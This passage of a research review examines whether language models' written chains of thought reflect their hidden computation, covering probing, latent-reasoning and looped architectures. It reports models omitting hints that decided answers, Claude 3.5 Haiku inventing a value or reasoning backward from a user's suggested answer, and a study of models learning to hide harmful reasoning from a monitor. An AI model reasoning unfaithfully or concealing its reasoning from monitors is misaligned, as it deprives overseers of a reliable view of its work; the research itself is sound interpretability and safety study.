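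However, where that point falls depends heavily on the method. For the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B, one method put it at layers 43 to 46 and the other two at layers 57 to 61. For the smallest reasoning model, one method put it at layer 1 on school maths problems but at layers 20 and 24 on two other tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

Averages over long answers could also hide the few tokens that need a deep calculation. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) by asking for one-word answers about family relationships. In one story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, and Adrian and Juan are Jim's brothers. The model has to complete the sentence "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with "grandson". The stories had two to ten links.

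In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Training GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task made the pattern clearer, especially when they were allowed to lose some of their general language ability. Phi-4-Reasoning, a large model, answered up to 50 per cent of ten-link stories correctly at its middle layers but only 10 per cent at its last layer, where it often output a blank. Its final output therefore understated what its layers had computed.

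Claude Opus 4.5 also did more than refine in its late layers, where it got from 21 to 42 and then 49. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested what models could still do with layers removed and found that middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning, though each layer's apparent importance depended on the task, the model and the measure. Many models probably leave much of their depth unused on most tokens but can use more of it when it helps with a task.

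Training may explain part of this pattern. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems alone, the models did use more layers for later steps in a calculation. Training an existing Llama model on such problems mostly didn't have this effect.

### The longest chains solved without writing

A more direct test is to give models problems that require a known number of steps and stop them from writing anything before the answer. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, did this with a map of several equally long branches that meet at a central point. The model receives the map's connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to that end point.

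Suppose one branch runs from the centre through A and B to C, and another through D and E to F. If the target is F, the model can work backwards to E and then D, which is the answer. Nothing about D distinguishes it from A, so the model has to follow the branch back from F. The researchers counted this as a three-step problem and lengthened the branches to add steps.

| Model | Longest chain with no written steps |
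|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 5 |
| The best of the trained models, tested on longer chains than in training | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted a model as successful if it beat chance by any detectable margin with any number of branches. GPT-5.4 had its hidden chain of thought switched off. OpenAI doesn't offer further training for that model, so seven is a lower limit on what it could learn. The study also predates the strongest current models.

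The number of layers can't easily explain these limits. As with the cups, a model could take a shortcut. For every point on the map, it could find the point two places back, then use those results to find the point four places back, and then eight. Eight steps would take only three rounds, and the large models have dozens of layers.

The difficulty seems to be discovering a method. Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but models that had learned to solve five-step problems could go on to solve longer ones. Training gave no credit for completing part of the chain, so on long problems a model had no partial success to build on. When the trained models failed on chains longer than those they were trained on, they usually named a point on the right branch but hadn't followed it all the way back to the centre.

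Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and others (2025), in which small transformers trained on a mix of short and long problems learned to do at least 15 steps in a single pass. When models could write out the steps, they solved 20-step problems, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates. Writing out the steps made the task much easier to learn, even at lengths where the layers could probably have done the computation in a single pass.

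The necessity argument therefore has to account for two limits. The architecture sets one limit that holds however developers train the model, but for many tasks it is far above what models do today. The other limit reflects what models have learned so far, and developers could raise it by training models on gradually harder problems without written steps. The seven-step figure is evidence about the learned limit, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit on transformers.

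Claude Opus 4.5 solved just under half of the nested arithmetic problems from the filler experiments without writing or filler, which suggests a similar level of current ability. An arithmetic operation is a different calculation from a step back along a branch, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model that fails any such test may be unable to solve the problem in its layers, or may not use its full ability when told to answer at once. Extra training can bring out an ability that a prompt leaves unused, but it can also teach the model a new one.

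## What the written reasoning contributes

Writing out the steps makes long problems much easier for models, but the improvement alone doesn't show how the text helps. A written step can hold a result the model uses later, or show a reader where the answer came from. The model can also write a step after it has already settled on an answer.

### Three roles of a chain of thought

Suppose a model gets the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and writes "B = 5, so A = 1 + 5 = 6".

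The 5 may be a stored result that the model works out once, writes down, and reads back when it adds the 1. If so, changing the 5 to a 7 before the model continues should change the answer to 8.

The text may also be an explanation, which is accurate if the model added 2 and 3 and then added 1. The text can store a result without explaining it accurately, since the model could have guessed the 5 and still used it to get 6. Even when a model does calculate, its method may differ from the one it describes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 in 36 + 59, but it used a different method.

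Alternatively, the model may have reached 6 while reading the problem and written out the working only because it was trained or prompted to. Changing the 5 would then leave the answer at 6, unless the altered text overrode the model's earlier result.

A long chain of thought can contain all these kinds of text. Researchers have to look for the answer at earlier positions to find out whether the model had already reached it before writing the steps.

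### Text as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a chain of thought stores the state of a calculation but doesn't necessarily explain it. They ask the reader to imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in, and in each interval they can add one word to the board. The person would probably write down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else would understand, and might do several calculations in their head before adding one word.

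In the formal version, S₀ is the user's input and each cycle adds one token:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Here M is the model, S_k is all the text so far, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Only the text has to pass from one cycle to the next, because a program can rebuild the cached keys and values from it. It needs to contain only what the model requires to continue, and many different calculations can lead to the same text.

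Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One way to get the sixth number is to multiply the first by the fifth, the second by the fourth and so on, and add the products:

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

A program that works this way needs the five earlier numbers, but the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 hardly explains how it got 42. The list leaves out every multiplication and doesn't show which method the program used, because another formula gets each Catalan number from the one before it, in this case by multiplying 14 by 3.

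The list could also leave out results. A program that computed two numbers at a time and wrote only the second would produce 1, 5 and 42. The symbols also may not mean what they appear to mean. If a program added 10 to every number before writing it and subtracted 10 after reading it, it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and it would work just as well.

The whiteboard analogy understates how much a transformer can carry forward without writing it down. The person in the room has to redo any unwritten calculation within the next ten seconds, but a transformer can retrieve earlier unwritten results from its cache. DeepSeek V3 did this with the atomic numbers it had worked out over a row of dots. However, only layers above the one that computed a result can use it.

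The Catalan example also shows only what is possible. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider" might work as a code for something else, and they cite models that learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered accurately. But they also suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may incline a model to use words with their ordinary meaning. Experiments with numbers support this. When GPT-OSS-20B continued from a number in its working that had been changed to 611, it added 30 and wrote 641, which makes sense only if it treated 611 as the number 611.

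Levy and colleagues also deny that reasoning text is a faithful explanation at all, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. The text "2 + 3 = 5, 1 + 5 = 6" does not show how the model's layers add. But if the model did compute the 5 and use it to get the 6, the text is an accurate record of both results. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model does this, and the answer may vary from task to task.

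The two roles may conflict in practice, as Levy and colleagues point out. The tokens that best help a model continue a calculation may be repetitive, out of order or unreadable. If developers push the text towards a clear English account, they might remove some of what the model needs for the calculation.

### When the answer forms

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for the moment when a model arrives at each result in problems like the one about A and B. They tested nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the solution:

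A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

For every token position, layer and variable, the researchers trained a separate linear probe to read the variable's value. They then found the earliest position at which the probe for the best layer was right more than 90 per cent of the time:

t*(v) = min{t : max over ℓ of acc(t, ℓ, v) > 0.9}

Here v is the variable, t the position and ℓ the layer. In all nine models, A and B passed this mark only after the chain of thought had begun, typically a few tokens before the model wrote the value. While Qwen 2.5 7B was processing the problem, the best probe for A was right 17.9 per cent of the time and the best probe for B 50.5 per cent. Both reached 100 per cent during the chain of thought.

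The figure for A was exactly 17.8 per cent in five of the other models, so those probes probably always predicted the most common digit. For B, which takes only one addition, the figures ranged from 29 to 67 per cent. The models may therefore have done part of that addition in advance, or stored its result in a form that a linear probe reads badly. When a problem also defined a variable C that the answer didn't require, probe accuracy for C never exceeded 44 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the model seems not to have computed C when it wasn't needed.

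The same model can solve most of these problems without written steps. The table compares how well it did when the worked examples contained the full working, only the two results, or only the final answer.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Correct answers | B readable before writing | A readable before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| "B = 5, A = 6" | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
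| "A = 6" | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

Each row used the same kind of problem, so the model seems to do more of the calculation while reading when the examples leave less room for written steps. When an answer forms may therefore depend partly on the prompt, and a model that calculates while writing may still be able to calculate earlier.

The researchers used activation patching on Qwen 2.5 7B to test whether the answer depended on the written steps. They copied the hidden states at one equation, four layers at a time, from a run on a different problem into the matching equation, keeping the surrounding text unchanged. Patching the later parts of the chain of thought often made the model give the other problem's answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect.

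The patches also showed that when the model wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it depended on the states at "B = 5" and not on those at "B = 2 + 3". If the model had repeated the addition, the states at "2 + 3" should have mattered too, so it seems to have read the 5 back from the chain.

A hidden state at the token "5" contains both the token's identity and anything else the layers have computed there. Patching the state therefore has much the same effect as overwriting the written number, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states carry mixed information. Their results still support the idea that these models use the chain of thought to store results, and that the text accurately reflects those results. They don't show how the layers perform each addition.

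An earlier version of the study reached a different conclusion. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) reported that models solved the simple parts of a problem before the chain of thought began and the multi-step parts during it. In an April 2025 revision, a probe could read B in advance with 99.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.5 per cent in the published version.

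In the published version, no sum appeared in both the training and the test problems for the probes. Without this precaution, a probe could learn to output 5 whenever it detected the symbols "2 + 3", even if the model had not added them. This change probably explains most of the drop in the figure, though the researchers don't say so.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Kudo and colleagues chose problems where written steps were likely to help. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined a wider range of questions and found that a model often reaches its answer long before the text reveals it. The researchers tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, many of which require only recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder set that requires several steps of reasoning.

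At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. A probe read the activations at all positions so far. A forced-answer test interrupted the model and made it choose an option. A second language model read the text so far and guessed which option the first was leaning towards. When the probe or the forced answer was ahead of the second model's guess, they called the text performative. They don't mean that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

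On a history question, the probe predicted the right answer with high confidence before the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through each option several times. On a question about Python syntax, however, the probe favoured option B until the 38th step, when the model wrote a correction about Python 3 and the probe's prediction switched sharply to option C.

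These examples match the overall pattern. On the easier MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were much more accurate than chance from the start, while the second model lagged. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved together. Larger models tended to reach their answers earlier than smaller ones on the same MMLU questions, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the question.

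The researchers stopped the models once the probe's confidence in an answer reached 95 per cent. The table shows how much text this saved and how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Result of stopping early | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on MMLU | 96.7% | 94.9% |
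| Share of original accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

The best probe that pooled activations from many positions averaged 88 per cent accuracy across all positions in the MMLU chains. Probes that read a single token averaged at most 32 per cent, and guessing would give 25. The pooling probe may have combined some of the clues itself. The model produces the forced answers, so they are better evidence that it could already choose correctly.

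However, a model that can answer when interrupted may still benefit from the rest of its reasoning. On MMLU, stopping early reduced accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 per cent of its original value, so some of the omitted reasoning must have prevented or corrected mistakes. Goodfire notes that it can be rational for a model to keep reasoning after it is confident, if accuracy matters more than saving tokens.

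Phrases such as "wait" and "aha" roughly indicate uncertainty. They occurred about twice as often in responses where the probe's confidence was low as in those where it was high. But an individual "wait" didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. In their study of decorative reasoning steps, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe a self-check that had no effect. They altered numbers in the steps before the check and prompted the model for its answer. The written check was correct, but the model didn't use it and answered wrongly.

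Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that difficulty had a similar effect in mathematics. They tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on 250 school maths problems and on problems from the American competition AIME, each available in 11 languages. They cut the chain of thought short at regular intervals and made the model answer at once.

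With no reasoning text at all, the models solved about 20 per cent of the school problems on the first try in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers left more of the chain in place. To measure how often a model answered correctly before it had written the answer, they defined a latent reasoning score:

∫₀¹ a(r)(1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the fraction of the chain that remains, and a(r) is the model's accuracy at that point. Among the correct answers, g(r) is the share that already appear in the remaining text. The score is high when the model answers correctly early in the chain, before writing the answer down.

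| Model and language | School problems | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, English | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 7B, Swahili | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 32B, English | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 32B, Swahili | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The school problems are the same in every language, so the models' lower scores in Swahili must reflect their ability in that language. On the AIME problems, the score falls nearly to zero in both languages and for both model sizes.

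Liu and colleagues conclude that on the school problems the text mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. Their figures don't support such a strong claim. If the models had usually computed the answer before producing the text, they should have solved far more than 20 per cent of the problems without it.

The latent reasoning score also counts answers that depend heavily on the text. If the chain stops just before the last addition, the model has to do only that addition in its layers, yet a correct answer still counts as latent. The 20 per cent without any text is better evidence of hidden calculation, though the models may have recalled some of those answers from memory. The researchers found signs that the models had partly memorised the problems, but still judged latent reasoning to be evident in widely used languages.

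### Hints that the text leaves out

A chain of thought can store useful results and still leave out what decided the answer. In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. If a model changed its answer to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

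As Kudo and colleagues describe this standard, the text is faithful if it mentions the hint and the model would not have given that answer without the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The text therefore usually left out a hint that had changed the answer. According to Wang, such studies suggest that reasoning models mention these influences more often than ordinary models do, but still far from always.

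These rates are strong evidence that the accuracy claim doesn't hold in general, but they don't measure how much of a typical chain of thought is false. The researchers supplied a shortcut to the answer, and a model can use "the answer is C" without any intermediate steps. A chain that doesn't mention the hint could still contain a calculation that the model used to weigh the other options.

Both models mentioned hints less often on GPQA questions than on the easier MMLU questions. This need not contradict the finding that text tracks a model's answer more closely on hard questions, because copying a hinted option from the prompt is easy even though the question itself may be hard. The relevant difficulty is that of the method the model actually uses to reach its answer.

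### Calculating, guessing and working backwards

The hint experiments can show that something is missing from the text, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, comparing three problems in which the model wrote out a short calculation.

In one example, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The graph showed the model working out the square root, as it had written.

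Another problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't realistically calculate in its layers. It wrote down a value anyway, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation that could have produced it. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a statement without regard for its truth.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4 to find a number that would give 4 in the next step, when multiplied by 5. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so the correct answer, rounded down, is 3.

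The model wrote "0.8" and then "5 × 0.8 = 4" for both the square-root problem and the problem with the suggested answer. It got the 0.8 from the question in the first case and from the suggested answer in the second. A reader can't tell which happened from the written working alone, although the suggested 4 in the prompt is a reason for suspicion.

The false 0.8 may still have worked as a stored result, since the model wrote it down and could read it back for the multiplication. So a step can help produce the text that follows even if it misstates where its value came from. These are individual examples from one model, and an attribution graph captures only part of the computation. The examples show that true calculation, guessing and working backwards can all underlie similar text, but not how common each is.

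### When a task cannot be done without the text

One reply to the hint experiments is that they test cases where the model has little need to write anything. Emmons and colleagues found in a 2025 study that written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. They distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text that the model needs to compute it. A model can leave a simple hint out of a rationalisation without losing accuracy. If it needs a long calculation to use the hint, leaving out the steps should make it fail.

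Emmons and colleagues also tested whether models could hide harmful reasoning from a monitor, a second model that reads the text, when that reasoning required such steps. The models could learn to, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. Wang argues that reasoning takes place mainly in hidden states, but accepts that text is easier to monitor when the harmful behaviour requires complex step-by-step computation.

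This reply fits the evidence on when answers form. Models settle on an answer early on recall questions, where the text adds little and reaches the answer later, but on questions that take several steps, the text and the hidden answer develop together. Kudo and colleagues' models also seem to use written results in problems they could often solve without them, so text can be informative even when it isn't necessary.

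Written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it. Suppose a prompt hints that an accountant should favour one of two methods of valuing a company, and each method takes a page of calculation. The model may have to write out the calculation, and every number in it may be correct and necessary. But the hint could still have decided which method the model used, and that choice may take only a few layers. The text would then be a reliable record of the calculation but omit the reason for the choice.

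The set of tasks that require text also changes as models improve. Goodfire's comparison of model sizes suggests that a larger model may solve in its layers a problem that a smaller one has to write out in steps. A developer who relies on this reply would have to check what each new model can do without writing.

### Hidden states, text or extra computation

Even if changing a written step changes the answer, the reasoning might take place mainly in the hidden states that the text helps to organise. Wang sets out three hypotheses about what mainly carries multi-step reasoning, which predict different results when researchers interfere with a model.

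| Hypothesis | What carries the reasoning | Which change should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Results in the layers, which the text reports only in part | A change to those states while the text stays the same |
| Text | The meaning of the written steps | A change to a written step while the amount of computation stays the same |
| Extra computation | The additional work, whatever form it takes | More or less computation, with or without meaningful words |

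Wang considers hidden states the best default, partly because they can contain an answer, or information about whether it will be correct, before the text does. They can also be more accurate than the text. In one study, probes could still read the true situation described in a prompt when something else in the prompt had biased the model's output. In another, researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought. In larger models, this helped almost as much as written reasoning.

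The main evidence for the extra-computation hypothesis is that filler tokens can help even though they have no content. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why particular hidden states matter. When researchers replaced the states at a row of dots with those from another question, the model's answer shifted towards the other question's answer, even though the number of dots was the same. Wang also objects that the hypothesis predicts very little if people can attribute any improvement to extra computation after the fact.

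A similar objection applies to the hidden-state hypothesis. Every written token affects later computation through hidden states, so someone could describe almost any effect of the text as an effect of those states. When Qwen 2.5 7B reads back the 5 in "B = 5", for example, it uses both a written result and the hidden states at that position. Wang tries to avoid this problem by specifying that the hypothesis would lose support if changes to the text repeatedly had more influence than comparable changes to hidden states, or if extra computation alone repeatedly produced the same gains.

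The main weakness, which Wang concedes, is that few studies hold the amount of computation equal. Methods that add hidden reasoning often add computation too, as does a longer text. Wang therefore gives the most weight to experiments that change the text or the hidden states while controlling for computation, and treats probe results as only suggestive. By this standard, the early answers that Goodfire's probes found are evidence about timing but do not settle what caused the final answer.

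*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) shows that long reasoning can lose its advantage when shorter answers get the same token budget. The researchers prompted reasoning models to skip the long thinking stage and go straight to a solution, then measured how often at least one of k attempts was correct. With similar total numbers of tokens, several short attempts beat the usual long reasoning at most values of k. Other uses of the same computation may therefore provide some of the apparent benefit of a long chain. However, the models could still write steps in their solutions, and a user with several attempts needs some way to pick out the correct one.

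To compare the three hypotheses directly on the equations about A and B, researchers would need to repeat the same run several times with a different change each time. In one run, they would change the written 5 to a 7. In another, they would leave the text alone and replace a hidden state that carries the result. In a third, they would replace the written step with filler of the same length. Existing experiments have made each of these changes, but mostly in different models and on different problems.

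Wang also presents worked examples that compare changes to the text, changes to hidden states and matched increases in computation. In ordinary settings, the examples favour hidden states. Text matters more where the task makes the written steps essential, and extra computation matters more where performance depends mainly on how much of it the model can use. Wang therefore treats the priority of hidden states as a working hypothesis that may not hold for every task.

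## Models that feed hidden states back into themselves

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's output can return to the first layer only as a written token. Some newer models feed back a hidden vector instead, in one of two ways. A latent reasoning model passes the vector to the next token position in place of a token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times at one position and then writes a token as usual.

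### A vector in place of a token

Coconut (Hao et al.) and CODI (Shen et al.) are two widely studied latent reasoning models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains how both work.

After the question, a special marker starts the latent reasoning. The model runs the marker through all its layers and gets a final vector. The program feeds this vector into the first layer at the next position, instead of turning it into probabilities and sampling a token as usual. The layers then produce another final vector, which becomes the input at the position after that. Researchers call these inputs latent tokens. After a fixed number of them, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text to write its answer. CODI also passes each vector through a small two-layer network before it enters the first layer.

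A latent token can carry much more than a written one, because it keeps the information that sampling throws away.

Feeding hidden states back also lengthens the hidden chain, which filler tokens can't do. In the earlier three-layer toy model, the longest chain was still three cells even with a hundred dots. With latent tokens, the opening marker and six vectors let a chain pass through the three layers seven times, for a total of 21 cells, before the model writes anything. Opaque serial depth therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of consecutive latent tokens. If a developer replaced an entire chain of thought with latent tokens, the hidden chain could be as long as the reasoning.

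The models learn to use these vectors from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps, and training replaces those steps one at a time with latent tokens until no written steps are left. CODI learns to solve problems in two ways at the same time, with written steps and with latent tokens. Its training pulls the hidden state at one key token in the latent version towards the state at the same token in the written version.

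### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. A simple recent example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 with 22 layers. As Raschka describes it, the vector at each position goes through all 22 layers, then returns to layer 1 at the same position and goes through them again before the model produces probabilities for the next token. The model does 44 layers' worth of computation with the weights of 22. The second pass starts from a different vector, so it produces different keys and values, and the cache is as large as a 44-layer model's.

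Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a more flexible version with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, four shared layers that repeat, and two closing layers. After each loop, the output of the last shared layer returns to the first one. The model combines it there with the output of the opening layers, so every loop has access to the original input. With r loops, a token passes through

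2 + 4r + 2 layers

or 36 layers for 8 loops, 132 for 32 and 260 for 64. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, which lets whoever runs the model choose the number later. The program can also stop early at a token if two successive loops give almost the same probabilities.

Performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, but school maths and programming benefited from more. Raschka also describes a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step maths. This is consistent with the result from the small model that stopped failing two-hop questions when it ran the same layers twice.

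Looping makes a model's chains of hidden computation longer, but each chain still ends when the model outputs a token after its last loop.

| | Latent reasoning model | Recurrent depth |
|---|---|---|
| What returns | The final vector | The output of the repeated layers |
| Where it goes | The first layer, at the next position | The first repeated layer, at the same position |
| What multiplies opaque serial depth | The number of latent tokens in a row | The number of loops before each token |

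The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues proposed doesn't fit exactly into either column, because it samples a token at every step but also mixes the previous position's final vector into the new token's embedding. People can read each token, but a result can pass from one position to the next without appearing in the text. The hidden chain of computation can therefore continue through the whole answer, unless the vectors are readable too. According to Raschka, a one-billion-parameter model of this kind wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems with no loss of accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions.

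### Reading the latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, each using six latent tokens. They first checked whether the models needed those tokens by stopping the latent reasoning early and making the models answer.

On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without latent tokens as with them. The puzzles ask whether something belongs to a category, given a chain of "is a" statements. Earlier work had proposed that Coconut solves them by exploring several routes in parallel. The model may still do some kind of search, perhaps while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the latent tokens for that.

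The apparent advantage of latent reasoning on these puzzles probably came from differences in training data. Coconut and CODI were trained on worked solutions, while the models that answered directly were trained only on questions and answers. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, the direct answers were as accurate as Coconut's and within 0.4 percentage points of CODI's.

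The models did need latent tokens for school maths problems, so the researchers looked for the expected steps there. They applied the logit lens to each final vector and took the ten most likely tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The Coconut version of GPT-2 correctly answered 70. These were among the top three readings at successive positions, with uninformative ones left out:

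3 and 10 → 30 → 5 and 8 → 40 → 30 → 70

The model seems to have worked out each product from its two factors and then retrieved the 30 to add to the 40. A program searched the other problems for complete solutions like this, in which each step's inputs appear before its result. The table gives the share of correctly answered problems where the program found one.

| Model | Every number must appear in the latent tokens | Numbers from the question also count |
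|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

The researchers emphasise the figures on the right, which range from 65 to 93 per cent. Counting numbers from the question is reasonable, because attention can fetch the 5 and the 8 directly. But for three of the models, the search then mostly confirms that the intermediate results are readable and in a possible order. Chance can't explain much of this, because when the program looked for solutions to five unrelated problems, it found at least one only 2 to 8 per cent of the time.

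A second test didn't require the researchers to know the solution. They guessed which calculation a latent token might represent, changed one of that calculation's numbers in the question, and checked whether the value decoded from the token changed to the new result. They tried three such changes for each step. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, they confirmed a full chain of steps for 93 per cent of correct answers when at least one change per step had to work, and for 67 per cent when all three did. They confirmed far fewer chains for wrong answers. Coconut scored up to 49 percentage points lower on this test when it was built on Llama, so the choice of base model can also affect how readable the vectors are.

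These tests show that the readings follow the calculation, but the answer might not depend on them. Engels and colleagues cite earlier experiments that used activation patching to check this. In one of them, researchers trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B and gave it problems with three steps. A team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 people:

3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

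8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens showed the 8 at the third latent vector and the 16 at the fifth. When the researchers replaced either vector with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result, accuracy stayed the same. Averages from problems with different results lowered it. Replacing the fifth vector with one of these averages made the model give the answer that matched the new result much more often than replacing it with a random vector did, though the model usually didn't switch to that answer. The question still implied the original answer, and the model could work out part of the problem from the question alone.

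To remove that second source, the researchers obscured the numbers in the question by averaging the model's states over 50 versions of the question. The model then almost never answered correctly. Adding latent vectors from unrelated problems with the same intermediate results raised accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in normal runs. The vectors therefore carried results that the model could use without access to the original numbers.

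In this small model, latent reasoning also worked about as well as written reasoning. On the maths dataset GSM8K, the same network got 36.7 per cent right when it answered directly, 42.1 per cent with written steps and 41.6 per cent with latent tokens.

Both groups warn that these models may be unusually readable because they learned from written solutions. Training a model's latent reasoning only with rewards for correct answers would do less to keep its vectors close to words. The largest of these models had little more than a billion parameters, and all of them solved short problems. The results also don't cover looped models, where the hidden steps happen between layers at one position.

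### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable states

DiffusionGemma, a large model Google released in June 2026, shows how much opaque serial depth depends on which states count as readable. It uses the same basic network as Gemma 4 26B A4B, but it starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times instead of writing from left to right. During each revision, every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

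The model passes two things from one revision to the next. One is the current block of tokens, which anyone can read. The other is a vector for each position:

s = softmax(ℓ) W_E

Here ℓ contains the model's slightly rescaled scores for every token at that position, and W_E is the table of embeddings. The vector is an average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. If "for" has a probability of 55 per cent and "you" 40 per cent, the vector is mostly a mixture of their embeddings.

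Engels and colleagues calculated the opaque serial depth under two assumptions. If only the finished block counts as readable, the 48 revisions form one hidden computation with a depth of up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model. If what passes between revisions also counts as readable, the upper bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. The first figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from how the researchers classify the states between revisions.

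To test the classification, they restricted each vector to tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on maths, science and programming benchmarks. Even after the first revision, more than 85 per cent of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word at the same position or nearby in the final text. The vectors seem to contain mostly guesses about that text.

This is good evidence for the lower figure, but it applies best to the restricted version of the model. The original also passes on less likely tokens, many of which don't resemble the final text. The researchers can't rule out that some carry hidden reasoning.

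Even readable states may not show how the model got from one to the next. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer first. It began with 9, then filled in its working further down and changed the answer to 8. An ordinary model can't revise an earlier token this way. In another task, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 and used it to work out later numbers before replacing it. People could read this intermediate result between revisions but not in the finished text.

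In tests where a second model tried to infer what had influenced an answer, DiffusionGemma's text was about as informative as Gemma 4's. Part of the reason may be that DiffusionGemma writes long answers in many blocks. Only a finished block's tokens pass to the next block, so long reasoning still has to go through text.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. In *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, it linked the technique to better performance but warned that Astra would reveal less of its thinking. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis of the report, says The Information also compared the technique to Geiping and colleagues' design and said OpenAI was limiting use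 of the technique to keep the written reasoning readable.

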